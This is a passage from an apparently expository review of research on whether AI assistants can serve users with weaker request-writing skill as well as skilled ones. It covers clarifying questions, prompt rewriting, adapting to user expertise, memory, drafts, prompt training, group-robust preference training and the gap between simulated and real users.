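The trained model asked far more often than GPT-4o when it should have, but also when it shouldn't have. In the earlier example, asking Colin gained a net 2.2 and asking Ruth would have lost 0.6. With those values, the trained model's pattern of asking would be better than GPT-4o's unless clear questions outnumbered ambiguous ones by about six to one. That could easily be the case for an assistant that mostly gets simple factual questions.

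### Learning to recover hidden details

A weakness of these methods is that nobody knows exactly what a real user left out. M R and colleagues avoid this by starting with a complete description and hiding parts of it. They chose image generation as the task because detailed descriptions of photographs already exist. The training works as follows:

1. A language model splits the description of a photograph into separate details, at least 20 for each photograph, and writes a yes-or-no check for each.
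2. The researchers hide between one and 15 of the details, choosing important ones more often, and a language model rewrites the rest as a short request.
3. The assistant, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-8B, receives only the request. It asks as many questions as there are hidden details, though it isn't told the number beforehand. A simulated user has the whole description but answers only what the assistant asks.
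4. The assistant writes a full description of the image it thinks the user wants. Another model runs the checks, and the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered becomes its reward.
5. The assistant attempts each request 32 times. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

In one case, the request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. The hidden details included the black horse and buggy on the sign. Few people would guess that, so the assistant could recover it only by asking about the sign.

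The last step matters because an assistant can guess some details without asking, such as that the sky is blue. Training uses *r* − *r̄*, where *r* is the reward for one attempt and *r̄* is the average over all 32. Details that every attempt guesses raise both numbers equally, so they don't affect the difference. The difference mostly rewards better questions, so the method approximately maximises the value of information over the whole conversation.

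With new photographs and simulated users, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the hidden details and the trained model 78.2 per cent. When they could not ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8 per cent and the trained model 13.6 per cent. The improvement therefore came from better questions, not better guesses.

The trained model was less good at deciding when to stop asking. When it could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details, it asked fewer than one per detail and recovered less. The same happened to a second version that M R and colleagues had trained with impatient simulated users, who might stop answering at any point. Recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the version and the user. The loss was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for the number of questions, so the models seem to have missed details because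 they asked fewer questions rather than worse ones. One likely reason is that the number of questions was fixed throughout training, so neither version practiced deciding whether to ask another.

Training with impatient users didn't help with impatient users either. It led to 65.9 per cent of the details being recovered from them, compared with 69.1 per cent after training with patient users. Patience was the only user characteristic the simulation varied. M R and colleagues also plot recovery against the number of hidden details, a measure of how vague the request was, but don't test whether training helped more with vaguer requests.

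### The trial with 76 people

M R and colleagues then tested the patient-trained version on people. Each of the 76 participants completed six sessions, for a total of 456. In each session, they looked at a photograph and wrote a request for an image like it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point and have the image made. Everyone used the trained model for three photographs and the untrained one for the other three.

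| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The similarity measure compares numerical representations of two images, and equals one when they are identical. The trained assistant nearly doubled the gain from asking, but both gains are small, and it is unclear whether people would notice the difference. Participants had written a median of 74 words before the first question, which left less for the questions to uncover than in the simulation. The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. The researchers found no significant difference among those who answered one or none.

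They suggest that people stopped sooner with the trained assistant because they felt they had told it enough. That is plausible, but people may have stopped because they were tired of answering its questions, which were about 21 words longer on average. The training reward did not account for length, unlike CollabLLM's.

Both assistants asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped them. The trial therefore tests what an assistant should ask, but provides no evidence about whether an assistant can tell when to ask. It also had no group whose assistant never asked questions, so the time saved was measured only against an assistant that asked worse ones.

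### When more questions stop helping

In image generation, the user can answer every question by looking at the photograph. Software is a harder test because people who report a bug often don't know what caused it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took real bug reports, removed some information and gave them to a coding agent. The agent fixed 23.7 per cent of the bugs across 700 of these incomplete reports, compared with 43.8 per cent with the full reports.

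The researchers then had a separate model question a simulated user before the agent began work. They compared GPT-5 with CLARITI, an eight-billion-parameter model they had trained to ask these questions.

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

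CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three of the 250 bugs, so the two are about equally good, but CLARITI asked 41 per cent fewer questions. More of its questions were about the error itself, which seemed to be the most useful information for the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that as the number of questions rose, success levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of them.

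Only about 37 per cent of the questions from either model were answerable. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report answered it and the shortened one didn't. A real user might know things the full report left out, or could run a command to find out, so the true share is probably higher, but some users would know less than the report says.

The questions users could answer tended to be about things they could see or do. A user asked to "Share the stack trace" already has the text on screen, and "Which Python version?" has a short, definite answer, whereas "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the program's internals. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions from CLARITI's training, the agent fixed only 24.4 per cent of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions.

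Similarly, Colin can say when he first saw the mould, whether he has told anyone, and whether it is on an outside wall, but he probably can't say whether the damp is penetrating or rising, or which clause of the tenancy agreement covers it. An assistant that knows housing law can work out much of that from his description and a photo of the agreement.

### Who gains from being asked?

One objection to asking is that questions are a burden, which may be heavier for people who specify their goals badly. The worked example set the burden of a question at 1. For someone who types slowly or is writing in a second language, it might be 3, and Colin would then gain only 0.2 from being asked. Questions can also draw out private information, as Shaikh and colleagues warn in both of their studies. A tenant may not want to tell an assistant about his health or immigration status, even if it would strengthen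 the letter.

The CollabLLM trial suggests that well-chosen questions needn't take more time overall, but poorly chosen ones do. An assistant can also reduce the user's effort by offering a few answers to pick from, or by producing a draft first and asking about the gaps. Colin could then use the draft as it is if he doesn't want to answer more questions.

A harder objection to rebut is that asking assumes the user knows the answer. If Colin doesn't know, asking him wastes his time, and a confident wrong answer from him may be worse than a guess by the assistant. He also can't answer questions about preferences he hasn't formed yet.

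But a question also gives the user information. When the assistant asks Colin whether he has reported the damp before, he learns that an earlier report matters. The ability he lacked most was telling which facts matter, and the question helps him do that without having to know any housing law. Even if he can't answer, he knows what to look for.

The most important objection for inequality is that articulate people may also give better answers. This did little harm in the worked example, because Ruth had already supplied nearly everything and the assistant didn't need to ask her. But suppose Ruth and Colin make equally vague requests for a letter claiming compensation for belongings that the damp has ruined, and the assistant has a 60 per cent chance of guessing right for either of them. If it asks no questions, both get 6.8. Ruth keeps receipts and can answer anything, while Colin can answer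 only a quarter of the time. If the assistant asks both, Ruth gets 9 and Colin gets 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6.8 − 1 = 6.6. Asking creates a gap of 2.4 between them and leaves Colin slightly worse off than if the assistant had guessed.

An assistant's questions should narrow the gap between skilled users and others when the skilled users have already said what matters and the others could say it if asked. Questions are more likely to widen the gap when a task is so open that everyone leaves a lot out, because the result then depends on how well users answer.

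The form of the question also matters, and training may have moved M R and colleagues' assistant in the wrong direction. It asked more broad questions than the untrained model, such as "What should be included in the foreground", and fewer yes-or-no questions. Broad questions brought longer answers and better images from native English speakers who had the photograph in front of them, but they also leave much of the specifying to the user. If an assistant asked Colin what details his letter should include, he would face the same problem he started with. "Have you told your landlord about this before, and when?" requires far less of him. A reward for recovered details will favour broad questions as long as the simulated user answers them well, so developers who want to help people like Colin would need to train with users who struggle to answer such questions.

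None of these trials reports whether questions helped less skilled users more than skilled ones, which is the evidence most needed for premise 5. M R and colleagues' trial could provide a first estimate without new participants. Each person wrote six requests before the assistant asked anything, and the requests varied in length, with the middle half between 43 and 121 words. Researchers could measure a person's skill by how closely three of those requests matched their photographs, then see how much the questions improved the other three. Using separate photographs for the two measurements would avoid a misleading result, since a request that happened to be unusually poor has more room to improve. With 76 people, the estimate would be rough. It would also provide little evidence about facts that users don't know are important, because everyone in the trial could see the whole picture.

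## Rewriting requests, adapting to the user and teaching people to ask

Even after a good question, Colin still has to find the date of his phone call and type it in. Developers and teachers have tried other ways to make specification skill matter less. Software can reword a request before the assistant acts on it. An assistant can adjust to what the user knows, draw on earlier conversations or offer several drafts. People can also learn to write better requests.

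### Rewriting requests automatically

In *prompt rewriting*, a system automatically rewords or expands a user's request before the model acts on it. This mainly replaces the user's skill at wording. Rewriting failed in a large trial from December 2023. The trial used image generators that are now obsolete, so its figures are out of date, but the reason for the failure still applies.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *As Generative Models Improve, We Must Adapt Our Prompts*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned a bonus. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every request first, usually by adding detail. Participants did not know about the rewriting. The score measured how similar each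 image was to the target, on the same kind of scale that M R and colleagues used.

The researchers also ran the requests from each of the first two groups through the other group's model, to separate the effect of the model from the effect of what people wrote.

| Who wrote the requests | Which model made the images | Gain over DALL-E 2 users |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
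| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) |
| DALL-E 3 users, with hidden rewriting | DALL-E 3 | 0.0069 |

About half of the 0.0164 gain came from the better model, and the other half came from changes in how people wrote their requests. DALL-E 3 users wrote requests that were 24 per cent longer than those of DALL-E 2 users, with a similar proportion of nouns and adjectives. The extra words were therefore probably description, but they did little to improve DALL-E 2's images.

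The better model improved the weakest images most, which narrowed the spread of scores. The gain from changed requests did not differ significantly between weaker and stronger performers. Everyone had an image generator, so the experiment measures how a better model changes the gap between performers who have one, but not how that gap compares with the gap when nobody does.

Hidden rewriting removed 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's benefit over DALL-E 2 (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 76). People still did slightly better than with DALL-E 2, so MIT Sloan's *Study* mistakenly describes this as a 58 per cent fall in performance. They would have done about as well, or better, if prompts they wrote for DALL-E 2 had been given to DALL-E 3 unchanged. The true harm may be a little larger, because the researchers could not switch rewriting off completely in the comparison group.

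The version published in *Information Systems Research*, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, adds an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 1,857 people designed logos for imaginary clients. The better model accounted for 93 per cent of the gain, and rewriting prompts made no significant difference (+3.2 per cent, with an interval from −5.6 to +12.1). A language model judged the logos. The researchers also tried human judges, who often disagreed with one another.

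### What a rewriter cannot add

The two tasks differ in how much harm an invented detail does. Suppose two people look at different photographs and both type "a red bicycle against a wall". A rewriter receives the same words from both, so it has no basis for treating them differently. If it adds evening sunlight, it may help one person but will hurt the other, whose photograph shows the bicycle in the rain. A brewery logo has no photograph to match, so many kinds of embellishment will do.

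Information theory has a general form of this point. Let *G* be what the user wants, *X* the request and *R* the rewritten request. If the rewriter works from *X* alone, then

I(G; R) ≤ I(G; X)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rewriting can't make a request more informative about its author's aim. It can put the information into a form the model handles better, and it can add what most people would want. That is enough when the facts are all there, as they were in the medical questions that a rewriting step slightly improved.

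A rewriter could also help Colin by turning his sentence into a request for a formal letter that asks for an inspection and sets a deadline, but it could not supply the date of his complaint.

A rewriter can do better if it has more than the request. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) gave five language models the conversation so far and found that they rewrote users' requests effectively, and better when the conversation was longer. The models also filled gaps with plausible assumptions, which, like an assistant's other guesses, best suit people in common situations.

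### Suggestions the user can edit

If the user can see the rewritten request, they can remove a wrong assumption before it does harm. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves pieces of a person's own past requests and offers them as building blocks for the next one. Participants often started from these suggestions, then deleted or revised whatever did not fit. Those edits are a fair indication of what a hidden rewriter would have got wrong. Participants said the suggestions helped prevent omissions, and one said they "helped narrow the range". People did more of the work before sending the request and spent less effort correcting the answer.

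*Mutable Transcripts* (2026) tried something similar with the conversation itself, letting people work from a rewritten history. Participants mostly found the rewritten threads cleaner and easier to reread, especially when the task was well defined, but they also described trade-offs.

These findings concern how people worked and what they thought of it, so they are weak evidence that visible rewriting produces better results. Jahani and colleagues' design could test that by adding a group that sees GPT-4's version and can change it before submitting. I would be surprised if that group did as badly as the one with hidden rewriting, since anyone looking at the target picture could delete the evening sunlight.

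But editing requires judgment. Colin can easily correct "you want to stay in the flat" if it is false, but he may not notice if the rewritten request refers to the wrong country's housing law.

### Adjusting to what the user knows

Colin might also want an answer he can follow. An assistant that adjusts to the user's expertise helps with wording, because he doesn't have to ask for plain language. It may also help him judge the answer, since people can check an answer more easily if they understand it, but it doesn't supply any missing facts.

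The assistant first has to work out what the user knows, and the request is a poor guide because anyone can paste in a sentence full of jargon. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o the same questions five times and asked it to rate the user's expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". With the simplest instructions, its answers often changed between runs, and on one set of questions 83 per cent of them were "unknown".

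Their method, PASSING, therefore asks the user questions about the subject, not the task. Beforehand, a language model practises on simulated users to develop strategies for what to ask and how to phrase it. In the conversation, the assistant asks a question, records what the reply reveals about the person's knowledge and reasoning, and repeats this until it has enough information or reaches a limit. It then estimates the person's level and writes an answer to match. The questioning took 1.2 rounds on average.

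With human participants, PASSING identified the right level 56 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. A method that used past conversations was right 16 to 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among five levels. But that method estimates general expertise, so it had little chance of identifying what someone knew about one question. Cao and Huang also had participants act out an assigned level, using a list of what somebody at that level would know, whereas a real novice may misjudge how much they understand.

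Ratings of how well the answers suited the user averaged 4.6 with PASSING and 3.4 with the other method. Ratings of factual accuracy also rose, from 3.7 to 4.5. Finding out a user's level shouldn't make an answer much more accurate, so the raters may partly have rewarded an assistant that seemed attentive. In tests with simulated users, comprehensibility improved by only about 4 per cent and accuracy hardly changed.

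Beginners may not prefer simpler answers. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, studied 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Copilot answered at a proficient or expert level in 77 per cent of them, and users at every level of expertise tended to have a better experience when it did. They tended to have a worse experience when answers were below their level, particularly on complex tasks. An assistant that is unsure of a user's expertise should probably answer at a higher level, although users can be pleased with answers they have not understood.

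An assistant is most likely to talk down to people when it guesses what they know from who they are. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) gave four models profiles of Indian and American students and found that all four wrote simpler explanations for students with low incomes, even though a student's income doesn't show whether she understands algebra. The differences ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations.

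*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found a related problem in feedback on identical essays. When the prompt identified the student as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled, the feedback contained more praise and less constructive criticism. These students might well enjoy such feedback more but learn less from it.

PASSING avoids some of this by asking about knowledge directly. Developers could also limit the damage from a wrong estimate by having the assistant adapt only the text addressed to the user. It could explain to Colin the duty to repair in short, simple sentences, but his education is no reason to weaken the letter to his landlord.

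### What memory adds, and for whom

An assistant with memory can reuse what the user said in earlier conversations, so the user has less to put into words and less need to know which facts matter. If Colin once mentioned that he rents from a private landlord, he doesn't have to realise that it matters now.

The drawback is that an assistant has more to remember about people who have used it a lot. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) measured how much this extra history helps on a benchmark for personalised predictions. (A LoRA is a small set of extra weights that adapts a model, in this case to one person.) Its method scored 0.560 out of 1 with a single record of the user's past behaviour and 0.621 with the full history. A near-newcomer therefore scored about 90% as high as an established user, mostly because the method had already learned patterns that many users share.

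*From Personal to Collective* (2025) also found that a memory pooled across users improved results for the least active quarter of users by up to 18 per cent. It helped the most active quarter too, because relying on their personal histories alone had made the model's output too narrow.

Both results come from tasks where other people's behaviour is a good guide. A pooled memory could help with the tone of Colin's letter, but it can't contain the date he rang his landlord. The length of a user's own history matters much more for private facts like that. Suppose each conversation has a 5 per cent chance of recording any given fact that a later request will need. After ten conversations the assistant has 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, of those facts, and after a hundred it has 99 per cent.

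Workers with degrees use AI more often than those without, so memory could give them a further advantage. By the same arithmetic, that advantage may not last, because someone with two hundred conversations is hardly better off than someone with one hundred. A light user could also catch up by uploading a document such as a tenancy agreement. But new facts keep arising, and Colin's assistant won't have the date of last week's call unless he has mentioned it.

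### Choosing among drafts

Memory doesn't help someone who has never decided what they want, but seeing alternatives may. *DimSteer* (2026) applies this idea to writing. The tool identifies ways a text could vary, such as how warm, direct or deferential it is, and turns them into controls. Colin would probably never type "make it less deferential", but if he saw the control, he might realise that the deference was what bothered him.

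Choosing among drafts spares users from having to word their goals and from some of the work of knowing what they want, but it relies more on their judgment. In the earlier example, a letter was worth 10 with the right details and 2 with the wrong ones, and the assistant guessed right 60 per cent of the time. If it writes three drafts with independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4³, or 94 per cent. Someone who can spot the right one gets a letter worth 9.5 on average, less the effort of reading three. Someone who can't tell them apart gets 6.8 on average, the same as from a single draft, and has more to read.

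So drafts could narrow the gap between people who word their requests well and those who don't, but widen the gap between people with better and worse judgment, as the AI adviser in Kenya seems to have done. Three drafts from one model will also tend to share mistakes, so 94 per cent is probably too high.

Offering more choice has drawbacks, even for people who are good at judging the options. In Kim and colleagues' trial, some people found the trained assistant's options "overwhelming". Others complained that the ordinary model, which was told to explore their goals, "wasted time" before it started writing, although its options also gave people ideas of their own.

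### Teaching people to specify

Teaching people to ask well, unlike rewriting their requests or adapting to them, still relies on their skill, so its value depends on whether that skill stays useful. *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants* reports that engineered prompts raised GPT-3.5's average on a medical school exam from 59.2 to 69.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 81.4 to 84.6, but did not significantly improve the results of three newer models. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, found that such prompts helped with the hardest of five clinical tasks and had mixed or harmful effects on the others.

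*What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) proposes that software handle phrasing and formatting, which vary from model to model, and that people learn to state their requirements, the conditions a result has to meet. People should learn this because requirements stay the same across models and software can't easily recover one that the user left out.

A randomised trial with 30 beginners compared conventional prompt training with practice in writing requirements. In the requirements training, learners described a customised Tetris game and an email proofreader fully enough for a model to rebuild them. If someone forgot the title above the game, a tutoring chatbot asked, "What's on top of the board?" If a description was vague, the software could build a game based on a misreading, to show the learner what they had failed to rule out. This training raised scores by 20 per cent, compared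 with 1 per cent for conventional training, and automatically optimising the prompts did not close the gap. However, the trial was small, and half of each score depended on how many requirements people had written down, which is what one group had practised.

A shorter lesson had less certain results. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) randomly assigned sessions of engineering students to 45 minutes on either writing requests for code or reading code. The lesson on writing requests included a template with blanks for the function's input, its output, how to turn the input into the output, and an example. Among the 55 students analysed, scores rose by 10.8 percentage points with the template lesson and 1.1 with the code-reading lesson (p = 0.056). The template group had also practised on the same type of problem as the test.

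Students' confidence in their prompting rose by 35 points after the template lesson and by 22 points after the other lesson, which didn't cover prompting. This is a reason not to judge such courses by how well people say they can prompt afterwards.

A one-sentence reminder of what to ask can help somewhat. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025), 300 people used a chatbot to find out about screening for breast or prostate cancer. Half first saw a reminder to find out their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were. A typical request was only seven words long. The reminder moderately improved the information people got, but that information was still far below the standard for informed decisions. Without the reminder, the answers earned about 13 or 17 per cent of the available marks, depending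 on the scale, though the models dated from 2024 or earlier.

In the group without the reminder, better-educated people got somewhat better information. This is modest direct support for premise 3. The researchers tested whether the reminder worked equally well with each chatbot but did not report whether it helped less educated people more.

Most of this research lacks that comparison. Tran and colleagues controlled for programming experience but didn't estimate whether the lesson helped less experienced students more. The concept map in the Texas study seemed to help students with little AI skill the most, but some evidence suggests the opposite pattern. In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, a largely qualitative study of medical students, those who knew more biochemistry wrote more precise requests and caught more errors, while weaker students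 struggled to direct the model.

There is also little evidence about how long the benefits last. Tran and colleagues tested their students in the same 90-minute session as the lesson. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) found that people did better in the three sessions after training than in the three before it, whichever of three sets of guidelines they had learned. But the study compared the same people before and after training, so they may have improved just with practice.

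Making people follow a procedure can backfire if it takes more effort than it saves. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, had pairs of employees at the retailer Gap Inc. write a one-page plan with Microsoft's Copilot. Some pairs could work as they liked. Others had to meet online, talk the plan through and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. The second group's plans averaged 10.7 out of 22, against 15.6 for the first, and 27 per cent of its pairs produced no plan, against 4 per cent. But many pairs in the second group couldn't connect, and that group worked in the afternoon while the first worked in the morning, so the procedure may not explain the whole gap.

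### Who does the work

These approaches move the effort of specifying to different people and different times.

| Approach | Who does most of the work | What the user may give up |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rewriting | Developer | Control over the request |
| Editable suggestions | User, before sending | Time |
| Adapting to expertise | Assistant, after a question or two | Privacy, and detail if the estimate is too low |
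| Memory | User, in earlier conversations | Privacy |
| Several drafts | User, when comparing them | Time, and anything no draft includes |
| Training | User and teacher, in advance | Time |

People who use assistants often recover time spent on preparation sooner. If a 45-minute lesson saves one minute per request, someone who sends ten requests a day recovers the time within a week, while someone who sends one a week needs most of a year. Offering everyone the same course could therefore attract mainly those who already use AI a lot, though a single good letter about a serious repair might justify the lesson even for someone who rarely uses it.

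Hidden help reaches people who would never take a course or read a tip, so Rebitschek and colleagues suggest building their reminder into the chatbot's instructions. They also warn that full automation could make people less involved in decisions that depend on their own judgment, such as whether to have a screening test.

The user may also learn less. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) found that programming students did about equally well on a task however they prompted, but that those who wrote good prompts aimed at understanding the material learned more from it. That matters for students, who are there to learn, but Colin mostly wants his wall repaired. A housing charity could save him from having to learn what to include by publishing a template with a blank for the date he first reported the damp. Someone who knows housing law would then need to think of asking for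 that date only once, and every tenant with the same problem could use the template.

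## Training and testing for a smaller gap

A developer who wants an assistant to serve Colin nearly as well as Ruth has to decide what training should reward and what counts as an improvement. Three invented assistants show why "a smaller gap" is too vague a goal. Each serves equal numbers of less and more skilled users, and scores are out of 100.

| Assistant | Less skilled users | More skilled users | Average | Prompt Equity Score |
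|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 98 | 84 | 0.83 |
| B | 75 | 85 | 80 | 0.94 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 1.00 |

A developer who maximises the average will pick A, and one who maximises the worst-off group's score will pick B. A developer who cares only about equality will pick C, although everyone does worse with C than with A or B.

The last column is a measure that Jin and colleagues proposed with their experiment on reworded medical questions:

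PES = 1 − σ / μ

Here μ is the mean of the groups' scores and σ is their standard deviation. For A, the mean is 84 and each group is 14 points from it, so the score is 1 − 14/84, or 0.83. The measure can help a developer choose between assistants that are equally good on average, but it doesn't measure how good they are, so an assistant that scored 5 for every group would also get 1.00. The score also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. The medical model scored 0.9959 for its right answers, but the formula gives about 0.98 for its wrong ones. Anyone who reports the score should therefore report each group's result next to it.

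None of these measures includes how people would do without an assistant. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) proposes requiring "uplift", which means every type of user must gain something from using the system. If less skilled users would score 60 on their own, A and B pass and C fails. The Kenyan business adviser would probably have failed too, since struggling owners seem to have done worse with it. Requiring uplift usually lowers the total benefit, especially when one type of user greatly outnumbers the others.

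### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary preference training is closest to choosing A, because it pools all the raters' choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling is an implicit rule for weighing people's preferences against each other. Pooling can badly neglect a group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that, with a limited feedback budget, there are cases where every way of maximising the average score leaves one group with an arbitrarily low score, even though that group could have had a perfect one.

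*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, trains for the worst-off group instead. If *L*_g(θ) is the average loss for group *g*, meaning how badly a model with parameters θ does on that group's examples, the aim is

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted the method to preference training. Leaving out a correction for group size, it works as follows:

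1. The developer sorts the raters' choices by group and gives each group a weight.
2. The algorithm draws a choice from one group and calculates the loss, which is high if the model favours the answer the rater rejected.
3. It multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast weights change, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss, with a larger adjustment if the group has a larger weight.
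5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, so groups that keep doing badly have more and more influence.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.7. If η is 1, one update changes their weights to 40 and 60 per cent.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this method on a small model, Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary preference training, the method improved results for the worst-performing country and reduced the differences between countries. They warn that optimizing only for the worst-off group may lower average performance, and they offer a setting that adjusts the balance between the two.

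In an earlier study, raising accuracy for the worst-off group slightly lowered average accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Models tend to take words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction, so they do badly on sentences where that clue misleads. Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.0 to 77.7 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 82.8 to 81.4. The large gains came only when the researchers stopped training early or otherwise kept the model from fitting its training examples perfectly. Once a model gets every training example right, no group is worse off in training, so the method has nothing to correct, even if the model will later fail on new examples from one group.

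Developers often don't know which group a rater belongs to, so the algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) finds the groups itself. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, and retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Then, in every round of training the assistant, it finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the assistant to raise that reward.

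The researchers tested MaxMin-RLHF on a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, ordinary training produced answers that, by the minority's standards, beat the original model's only 45 or 46 per cent of the time. MaxMin-RLHF raised this to between 56 and 60 per cent, and the majority's results were no worse. However, with only 50 test instructions, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss for the majority.

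Those groups differed in taste. In a smaller experiment, for example, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Training for less skilled users should involve less conflict, because Ruth and Colin want much the same letter but tell the assistant different things. The assistant can ask Colin for his dates without changing anything for Ruth. Skilled users lose out mainly if the assistant can't tell who needs a question, or if training for one group uses effort that would have helped the other.

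Training can't make up for information that users are unable to give. If Colin leaves out a date and can't supply it when asked, the assistant can't write him a good letter, so his group's loss stays high. The algorithm then keeps raising that group's weight, which leaves less for everyone else without helping Colin's group. Developers could avoid this by comparing each group's result with the best one possible given what its users can tell the assistant.

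### Has anyone done this for specification skill?

Nobody seems to have trained a model on groups defined by how well people specify what they want. In the closest work, *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and chose between system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They wrote 60 questions about personal finance and rephrased each in 24 ways, varying the language, how much the user seemed to know about finance, how wealthy they seemed, and whether they asked directly, sounded confused or had a misconception. They also used a similar set of medical questions. A language model scored the answers for missing substance, completeness and practical usefulness.

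Their method can combine several of 55 candidate prompts. Suppose one prompt gives two groups losses of 2 and 4, and another gives them 4 and 2. Either prompt alone leaves one group with a loss of 4, but using each half the time gives both groups an average loss of 3. The algorithm finds the combination with the lowest worst-case loss while keeping the average loss within 0.5 per cent of what the best single prompt achieves on the development questions.

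Across five models, the method reduced the worst loss by 13.7 per cent and the average loss by 13.1 per cent compared with no added prompt. It therefore improved answers overall but hardly changed the relative gap between the worst-served group and the average. Combining prompts also equalises only averages, since each person still gets an answer based on a single prompt. The rephrasings kept the same underlying question, so the experiment mainly tested wording and signs of the user's background, not whether the user had left out a fact.

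Research on robustness to phrasing has the same limit. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared ways of training small models on many phrasings of the same tasks. After training, the difference between the best and worst phrasing was still 40 to 57 per cent of performance. Of these methods, training on one phrasing at a time most improved performance on the worst phrasings, raising a one-billion-parameter Llama model's score on them from 0.210 to 0.363. Putting every phrasing of an example into the same training step narrowed the spread further, but mostly by lowering performance on the best phrasing. This is a partial move towards assistant C, and a developer who looked only at the spread would have counted it as progress.

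*TPO* (2026) combines protection for the worst-off group with protection against small changes in the numerical representation of a request. Those changes might simulate rewording, but not the omission of a detail such as a date. To address differences in specification skill directly, a developer could combine group DRO with the method of hiding details from a complete description, defining the groups by how much users leave out and how well they answer questions.

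### Simulated users are too helpful

Training or testing on that scale would require simulated users. A developer could give each of them the same facts and vary how many they volunteer, how clearly they write and whether they can answer a question. This method is cheap and repeatable, but simulated users have so far been a poor guide to real ones.

In the trial of medical advice, Bean and colleagues also ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, while people did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The simulated patients also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. How often they identified a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often people did. Because these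 simulated patients vary so little, a test that uses them can't measure a gap between users.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a similar problem in customer service. They had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, to an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded with 63.6 per cent of the people and with up to 77.8 per cent of the simulated users. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and it was polite about three times as often. Most simulated customers also specified their requests better than people do. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might say only that she needs help with a return.

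The error differs between groups of users. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries bring retail tasks to an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks from white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 per cent from Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the gap was almost 19 percentage points. The overall difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

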